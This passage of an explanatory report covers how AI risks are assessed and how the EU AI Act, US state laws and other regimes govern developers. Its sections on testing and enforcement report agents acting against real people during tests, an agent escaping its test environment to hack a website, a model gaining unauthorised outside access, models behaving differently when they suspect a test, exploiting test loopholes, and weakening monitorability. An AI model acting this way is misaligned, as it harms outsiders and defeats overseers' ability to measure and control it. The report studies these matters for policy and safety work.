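Economists need to measure bargaining power separately. They could compare industries before and after automation to see whether strikes still win concessions, and test whether governments spend less on schools and health care as taxes on wages supply a smaller share of their revenue. A drop in both strike concessions and this spending would support Kulveit and colleagues. If unions and voters kept winning protections in the most automated industries and countries, that would support Jedlička.

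Researchers could test whether harms amplify one another by comparing towns that lost many jobs to AI with similar towns that did not. If the towns that lost jobs recovered more slowly from cyberattacks or trusted accurate public information less, the harms would be amplifying one another. If not, the harms would only be adding up, and the accumulative hypothesis would lose one of its premises.

Counting incidents alone could miss the danger because harm from everyday use can build up without any single event that clearly breaks a rule, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out. Tracking total damage can also mislead. In the toy model with weakening repair and h = 1.1, damage grows by 1.1 in the first year but by only 0.1 a year when it reaches 10. Damage would then seem to be levelling off, even though the share that the society repairs each year would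 have fallen by half.

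## How the risks are assessed

A company has to decide whether to release a model, and a government whether to restrict it, before anyone knows how much harm it will do, so both need an estimate. Most assessments follow similar steps. Assessors list possible harms, describe how AI could lead to each one, and estimate how likely and how severe it would be. They then compare the result with a limit and keep monitoring the model after release. Most of this is voluntary, though Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it.

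### Listing the harms

Assessors can start from lists of risks that researchers have compiled. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reviews the academic literature, using the EU's definition of systemic risk. Its search found 1,781 documents, and the review included the 86 that were relevant enough. From these it drew 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. It also lists 50 sources of risk, such as opaque models, unclear responsibility and effects that build up slowly.

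The categories overlap. For example, a government that used AI to rig elections permanently would fit under democracy, power, fundamental rights and irreversible change. The categories are in alphabetical order, and the researchers deliberately did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible. Assessors can therefore use the list to check for harms they have forgotten, but not to decide which harms to worry about most.

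The risks on a list also depend on who writes it. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics, which has mostly studied injustice and other tangible harms, and AI safety, which tries to anticipate what more capable systems could do. An AI model rated 95.4% of the papers as not engaging substantially with the other field. An assessor who reads only one field's papers could easily miss risks that the other studies.

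*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 967 risks from researchers' frameworks with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of AI failures. Researchers emphasised governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together account for fewer than 15% of the incidents. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation.

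Developers' own documents were often no help in assessing risks. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, 64,116 model descriptions had a section on risks, but about 85% of those sections had no real information. Most still contained the unfilled template.

News reports favour events with a date and a victim, so the database includes a fake video of a politician but not a graduate whom nobody hires. The mismatch therefore does not show that researchers worry about the wrong things. Incident databases also do not record how often people use AI without harm. If recorded incidents double in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using it, or journalists may be paying more attention.

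### From a path to a limit

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a company goes from listing risks to reaching a conclusion about them. It covers misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, but not job losses or risks to elections.

Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report describes specific ways this could lead to catastrophe, then supports its overall rating with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. Another is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic knows about.

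This structure is useful because a critic can attack a single step. But many of the claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", which one reader might take to mean 15% and another 45%. If three independent safeguards each had that chance of failing, the first reader would put the chance of all three failing at 0.3%, and the second at 9%.

A company judges whether a risk is acceptable by comparing its findings with thresholds it has set. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 applies two thresholds to chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached only the lower threshold. It released the public version, Fable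 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

A company that sets its own limits can also change them. In its August report, Anthropic updated the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. Such changes may be reasonable when early wording turns out to be vague, but outsiders then have to check the limits as well as the test results.

Risk assessments can change as new evidence arrives. In the same system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

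### Marginal risk

Criminals broke into computers long before AI existed, so the total harm from cyberattacks says little about AI. Assessors therefore try to estimate marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. For cyberattacks, a simple estimate is

yearly loss = number of attacks × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $10 million. The yearly loss is $100 million. If AI raises the success rate to 1.5%, the loss rises by $50 million to $150 million.

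The answer changes if AI affects more than one input. If AI also doubled the number of attacks to 2,000 by making them cheaper, the yearly loss would be $300 million, of which AI would account for $200 million. If defenders used AI so well that only 0.8% of the original 1,000 attacks succeeded, the loss would be $80 million, which is $20 million less than without AI.

The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose each new model raises the success rate by a tenth of its previous value. In a series of five releases, none adds more than $15 million a year compared with the model before it, but together they raise the success rate from 1% to 1.61% and add $61 million a year. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor could therefore truthfully report a small marginal risk every time.

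These estimates are also very uncertain. If each of the three inputs could be three times too high or too low, their product could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction. The true loss behind the $150 million estimate could be anywhere from about $6 million to $4 billion. The three errors will rarely all be in the same direction, though, and if they are independent, a factor of about seven is more realistic, which still leaves a range from $22 million to $1 billion.

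Collecting data for a year might not help much. At these rates, about 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed without AI and 15 with it. Even if AI had no effect and the expected number of successes were 10 in both years, chance alone would produce a gap of at least five about 31% of the time.

### What a model test can show

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Testers choose a task that someone would have to complete to cause a particular harm, such as breaking into a simulated network. They usually weaken or remove the model's safeguards, give it suitable tools and count how often it succeeds. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems over two years, in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology.

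Such tests work well for assessing misuse because one capable person with one capable model may be enough to do the harm. Success is also more informative than failure, because a model that fails to break into the network might have succeeded with better tools. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with OpenAI's harness than with the standard one.

A model can also fail a few times by chance at a task it sometimes completes. If it fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. If each attempt cost $168, the median cost of a successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's test network, testing a single task would cost about $50,000. Attackers can afford repeated attempts too, so a 1% success rate may be enough for them.

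Tests can themselves be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI responded after agents took unapproved action against real people during a test. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. It resumed most testing about two months after reporting the incident. But safer tests may be less realistic, and a model without internet access may look less capable than it is.

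Testing a model on its own cannot show effects that depend on millions of users. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells someone that their bank is slightly less safe than another. A tester would mark the answer correct, and a single customer who moved their savings would do no harm. But if five million customers got the same answer on the same afternoon and moved their savings, they could cause a bank run. The harm depends on how many people ask, how similar the answers are and what people do next, none of which the tester can see.

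The same gap exists for most of the societal risks from AI:

| Risk | What a model test can show | What assessors also need |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Whether the model can break in | Number of attackers, speed of repairs, records of real attacks |
| Lost jobs | Which tasks the model can do | Adoption and payroll data |
| False information | How persuasive a conversation is | How many people it reaches, and field experiments |
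| Lost skills | How often the model is wrong | Repeated tests of people working without it |
| Concentrated power | Whether AI could replace officials or soldiers | Market shares, contracts and legal powers |

### Measuring effects on a society

Payroll records and surveys of AI use are the best evidence on jobs because they show what has happened to real people. But they record a change only after it has begun, and they rarely show its cause, so economists still disagree about why entry-level hiring has fallen.

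Field experiments are better at finding causes. Researchers randomly give some people access to AI in their daily lives and compare them with people who don't have it. The results can differ greatly from laboratory results. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, using a secretly slanted assistant for eight weeks shifted people's opinions only about a tenth as much as a single openly persuasive chat.

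An experiment on individuals can miss what happens when everyone has AI. Suppose researchers give AI to half of a group of job applicants, and that half writes better letters and gets more interviews. The experiment would suggest that AI helps people find work. But if all applicants used it, employers might stop paying attention to letters, and nobody would gain. To detect this, researchers would have to give AI to everyone in some towns and nobody in others, which is expensive and hard to enforce when chatbots are free.

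Where no data exist yet, assessors can ask experts for forecasts. These are useful because they turn a vague worry into a number that anyone can later compare with what happened. Forecasters who answer many short-term questions soon build up a track record, but rare disasters provide almost no such feedback. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophic attack at 1% a year and another puts it at 4%. The first expert would see a 90% chance of ten years without an attack, and the second a 66% chance, so ten years without one would barely help to decide between them.

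Forecasts of AI's capabilities are more likely to be checked, but they go out of date quickly. AISI's estimate of how long AI's cyber abilities take to double fell from eight months to 4.7 months in a single revision.

Scenarios are useful when people cannot agree on probabilities. A scenario describes one way events might unfold, so that planners can ask what they would do. Bengio and colleagues used scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, together with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. They consider it plausible that by 2030 AI progress could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. A labour ministry could work out how many people it would have to retrain in each case, and start with measures that help in all of them. However, a vivid scenario can make an unlikely event feel probable, even though each added detail makes the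 scenario less likely to come true exactly as told.

### Models that recognise a test

AI models may behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them, an ability called evaluation awareness. Test results may then be a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

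Anthropic's own figure for the model is lower, at 43%, but it measures something else. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it is the share of transcripts from automated audits in which the model's internal states linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

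How much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test matters more than how often it suspects one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, testers will see it misbehave in about 1.2% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real cases, it will misbehave in 4.6% of those, about four times as often. But if a model behaved the same way in both situations, its test results would be accurate even if it recognised every test. Testers could find out whether suspicion changes a model's behaviour by running the same scenarios while making the model more or less suspicious.

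METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in March that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August report also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests, so a high score may not reflect the ability testers wanted to measure. They warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

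Monitoring after release offers only partial protection. Developers often have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. AISI finds that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### Evidence that companies hold

People who assess societal risks need to know what AI is used for, and the companies that run the models have most of that information. The public knows roughly how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis, and how many Claude conversations concern elections, because OpenAI and Anthropic decided to publish the figures. Companies have good reasons to hold some data back, since conversations are private and technical details could help competitors. But withholding data also lets them choose which risks outsiders can study.

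Three METR reviews from late 2026 show how much a review depends on the reviewers' access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

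Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, the finding will become less reassuring as the models improve.

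METR had much more access for its November work on automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Greater access made METR's judgement better informed, but readers have little chance to check its reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had affected the evidence behind them. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

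### Acting early or gathering evidence first

With evidence this weak, governments face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early and waiting for proof.

People who want to act early point out that some harms happen before good data is available. On AISI's hardest test network, for example, OpenAI's models went from always failing to always succeeding within months. A government that had waited for clear evidence of this ability would have had very little time to prepare. And some harms, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, cannot be undone.

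People who favor gathering evidence before regulating reply that early fears are often wrong in ways that matter for policy. For example, many people feared AI propaganda tailored to each reader, but tailoring turned out to matter far less for persuasion than packing a conversation with factual claims. An early law against tailored messages would have burdened campaigns and missed the main cause of persuasion. Bad rules are also hard to repeal, because rules create offices, compliance businesses and firms that benefit from them.

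Suppose that AI adds either $10 million or $90 million a year in losses from cyberattacks, with equal probability, and that a free one-year study would reveal which. A safety measure costs $20 million a year and prevents half of the added losses. It loses a net $15 million a year in the first case and saves a net $25 million in the second, for an average gain of $5 million a year.

| Choice | Expected gain, first year | Expected gain, each of the next four years | Total |
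|---|---|---|---|
| Act now and never withdraw the measure | $5 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| Study for a year, then decide | $0 | $12.5 million | $50 million |
| Act now, study, and withdraw the measure if it wastes money | $5 million | $12.5 million | $55 million |

Acting at once is slightly better than waiting if the government can easily withdraw the measure, but waiting is much better if it cannot. If the high-loss case brings a further $200 million of irreversible damage in the first year, and the measure would prevent half of it, acting now gains another $50 million on average. Even a permanent measure, at $75 million, is then better than waiting.

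The case for acting early is therefore strongest for sudden, irreversible harms, such as biological attacks, and for measures that a government can easily undo. The case for waiting is stronger for job losses, which build up over years and appear in payroll data, though a recession could shorten the time available. Waiting leads to better decisions only if someone collects evidence in the meantime. A government that delays rules on chatbots without access to data on their use may know little more a year later.

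## Legal duties and voluntary commitments of AI developers

AI companies hold much of the evidence about their models' risks, so laws governing developers often require them to share it. These laws also require companies to look for dangers before release and reduce the ones they find.

Governments have a good reason to regulate the makers of models as well as the users. Training largely determines what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those abilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual images of children. The developer's choice of data and safety training determines whether a model can make them, but people may then make them wherever the model is available. Developers can also train a model to refuse questions about viruses, but they have much less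 control over harms that depend on other people's decisions, such as employers hiring fewer graduates.

### Which models the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act has two tiers of duties for developers. The lower tier applies to models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Their developers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

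The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", in the legal sense of a risk tied to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

Compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a poor measure of danger, and a fixed threshold can cover too many models or too few. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for general-purpose AI assumed that the upper tier would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years, many of them far from the frontier.

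Capable models can stay below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If the compute needed for a given quality falls threefold a year, as Davidson and colleagues note, developers can match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 10²⁴ two years later. Distillation takes even less compute. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on the 4 billion tokens that were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. This is in addition to the compute used to train the smaller model originally.

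Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the threshold also ignores where people use a model. A modest model that most hospitals rely on could do more damage than a huge one with few users. They think the EU's Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better. It applies its strictest duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

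A developer can calculate a model's training compute before release, and doing so costs less than running a full set of capability tests. The number of users is known only after release. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models need a closer look before release, as long as the Commission updates the threshold and regulators consider the number of users later. The safety code's drafters also want measures of capability, and a quick way for companies to show that a model above the threshold does not belong in the upper tier.

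### What developers must do

Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires companies in the upper tier to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect each model and its computers from attackers.

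The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. A company that follows the Code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) assesses each model before release as follows:

1. It identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios of how each could cause harm.
2. It analyses each risk using model tests, past incidents, forecasts and other evidence.
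3. It compares the result with limits that it has set in advance.
4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and starts again.

The company also has to estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached so far. It sends an unredacted copy of its risk management plan to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, and reviews the plan at least once a year.

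According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company has two days to report that its model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

Critics object that under this system each company sets its own limits and then judges whether its model meets them. The Code's defenders can reply that the company knows its model best and that test methods change too fast for a law to list them. The Code also requires a "state-of-the-art" plan, so a company cannot set limits as weak as it likes. Enforcing that requirement depends on the AI Office having enough experts to recognise a weak plan.

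Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed none of it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta may legally refuse, but it must then show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

### The four risks that every assessment must include

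The Code names four risks that companies must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists harm to democratic processes as one example.

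Job losses could count as a risk to society as a whole, but a company can easily leave them out for two reasons. First, job losses are not among the four named risks, so the company has to decide that they are systemic. Second, the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Older and cheaper models can also replace office workers, so a company could argue that the risk is not specific to its new model. The safety chapter's drafters want the Commission to confirm this narrow reading.

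Concentrated power fits the definition better, since exclusive access to the most capable model is one way AI could help a small group seize a state. But no company has to assess that danger unless the company puts it on its own list. A company is also badly placed to judge whether it has too much power itself.

Keeping the list of risks narrow is defensible. A developer can test whether its model helps people make a virus, but it has no comparable test for unemployment in five years' time, and governments have other ways to deal with lost jobs. But developers know which tasks people hand over to their models, and the duties would be more useful to economists if they included sharing that information.

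### Enforcement and its first test

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical talks with companies as the first step. If talks are not enough, the AI Office can demand information, request access to a model for testing and fine a company. It can also order the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

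Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the limit on fines:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

On a turnover of $65 billion, about Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026, the maximum fine would be $1.95 billion, or eleven days of sales. Losing access to the European market could cost more. If a fifth of those sales came from the EU, the sales lost to a ban would equal the fine after about eight weeks.

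Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were the first test of these powers. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said that AI providers should "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

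The law seems to have made companies disclose more. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). None of this shows yet that the duties have made a model safer.

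Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the disputed question of whether the Act covers such incidents at all. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority.

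However, Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The Commission could argue that a company with an upper-tier model on the market must therefore consider what happens during testing. If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap, because companies can use new models internally for months before release, and an agent can do damage outside the company during that time.

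The AI Office may also be too small to check what companies tell it. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, and that the Commission has proposed hiring 38 more. The drafters of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety team alone. A 60-member panel of outside experts supports the office and can alert it to systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. But the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, according to an open letter described by Uuk. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

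Tips from insiders could make up for some of this. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies, and another for firms that build products on those companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Large fines also carry a political risk. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. A regulator that fears retaliation may prefer to continue talks with companies instead of fining them. Researchers and campaigners have urged the Commission to use its powers early, because they think the first few months will set companies' expectations for years.

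### US states, South Korea and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

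New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. In the version Hochul and legislators agreed on, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up an office to oversee developers.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for its safety duties. The government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. China's 2023 rules on generative AI have no compute threshold. They require a company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. They do not cover models that companies develop but do not offer to the public in mainland China.

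| Law | Main duties of developers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure models, report incidents | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, or recall |
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
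| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China, generative AI rules | Security assessment and registration of services | Orders to correct faults or suspend the service |

The American and South Korean fines alone are too small to deter the largest companies much. A company with annual sales of $65 billion takes in a million dollars in less than ten minutes. The laws would have to work mainly through publicity and the threat of lawsuits or tougher rules.

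SB 53 covers a narrower range of harms than the EU's AI Act. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident involving particular dangers such as weapons or cyberattacks. Lost jobs and concentrated power do not fit this definition. Research comparing the two laws, cited by Schwab and colleagues, also found that SB 53 has no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count, and no duty to report near misses. If the same fault injured one patient in each of 200 hospitals, regulators could miss the pattern.

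Opponents of these laws say that compliance favours large firms. A safety team that costs $5 million a year takes 5% of revenue at a company with annual sales of $100 million, but 0.01% at one with $50 billion. Revenue and compute thresholds largely remove this problem by exempting most small developers. The EU's Code also allows simpler compliance for smaller companies. The objection will become stronger in Europe if the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP grows into the hundreds and the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged.

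The federal government has tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

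California's and New York's laws are so similar that complying with the second should cost companies much less than complying with the first, though their complaint about having to follow fifty different state laws is reasonable. If Congress overrode state laws without creating duties of its own, Americans would have to rely on voluntary promises and whatever European law requires of companies. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Their win may make a ban on state laws harder to pass.

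### Countries that host no leading developer

Most governments have to deal with models built by foreign companies. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty "middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but some influence over how companies deploy AI. They count the EU as one. Sixteen of the twenty have rules in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, model evaluation, bans and incident reporting.

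Only 22% of these provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models. Bans target uses of AI nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities usually can't intervene until someone misuses it. Almost all public bodies that evaluate models lack the power to act on their findings.

These countries might still benefit from the EU's law if companies applied its standards everywhere, as many did with European privacy rules. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether companies will do so. One side argues that a company can sell the same model worldwide and give the full risk documents only to European customers, which costs little because most of the expense is in building the model. The other side replies that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version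 for each market would be expensive. Together, these arguments suggest that safeguards that come from training are more likely to reach other countries than reports and paperwork are.

### Safety frameworks and the White House accord

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks before these laws existed, describing which dangerous abilities they would look for and what they would do if they found them. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The law may have encouraged some of that later work, since the EU's duties began in August of that year and California passed SB 53 in September.

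SB 53 lets the state penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework. This makes the voluntary promises in it enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague, since a company that promises little is unlikely to break its promises. A law with minimum standards, such as the EU's, reduces that incentive.

In September 2026 a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, so the accord also applies to systems far from superhuman. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls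 are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord covers Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code. But the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the common standards are due, so the first audits may start without them. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that misses a deadline may face only embarrassment and political pressure.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can check a company's claims only if the company gives them enough access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

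OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that set the scope of each group's work. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. New models appear every few months, so a delayed report may describe a model the company has already replaced.

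Redactions can also prevent readers from checking an evaluator's reasoning, as they did in METR's assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research.

The comparison with bank examiners is helpful but makes the present arrangement look stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish a bank, whereas METR can only publish what it finds, and Anthropic could decide not to renew its access. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it harshly, even if nobody asks them to hold back. The AI Office has the legal power to request access to a model without a company's invitation, but it would need enough skilled testers to use that access well.

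## Rules on uses and content, and liability for harm

The same chatbot can suggest recipes and rank job applicants, but a mistake in ranking applicants can do far more harm than a mistake in a recipe. Governments therefore regulate particular uses of AI and the content it produces, as well as the companies that develop it. If AI causes harm anyway, liability law determines who has to pay.

### Banned and high-risk uses

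The EU's AI Act bans some uses and attaches conditions to others. The European Commission lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, and recognising emotions at work or school. The newest ban covers AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or of children.

High-risk uses remain legal. They include sorting CVs, scoring exams, and deciding who gets credit or public benefits. The makers of these systems will have to assess risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight. The organisations that use them, which the Act calls deployers, will have duties too. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer that screens applicants with high-risk AI must:

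- follow the maker's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell applicants that it uses the system, and tell staff before using one on them
- report risks and stop using the system if it may be dangerous

Before a bank first uses AI to score borrowers, it must describe who could be affected, how the system might harm them, and how they can complain, then send the results to a national authority (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*). Public bodies have the same duty, but most private employers do not. Someone refused a loan can also demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

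Human oversight may be the weakest of these protections. In the experiment on greenhouse gas figures, people caught only 31% of the AI errors that took expertise to spot. Trained supervisors should do better, but a law that requires oversight can't guarantee that they will notice mistakes.

The rules also suit software sold for one job better than they suit general-purpose AI. If a small firm uses an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs, it can legally become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the maker's duties. The chatbot's developer would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but it is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The small firm would then be responsible for a model it cannot inspect.

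Amendments in July 2026 delayed most of the high-risk rules, which were due to start that August:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Marking and labelling of AI content | 2 August 2026 (2 December for marking by systems already on sale) |
| Ban on sexual deepfake systems | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 |

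The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so complying cost more than expected. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch warned in Euronews (2025) that the changes would hurt consumers, for example if a biased model denied them a loan.

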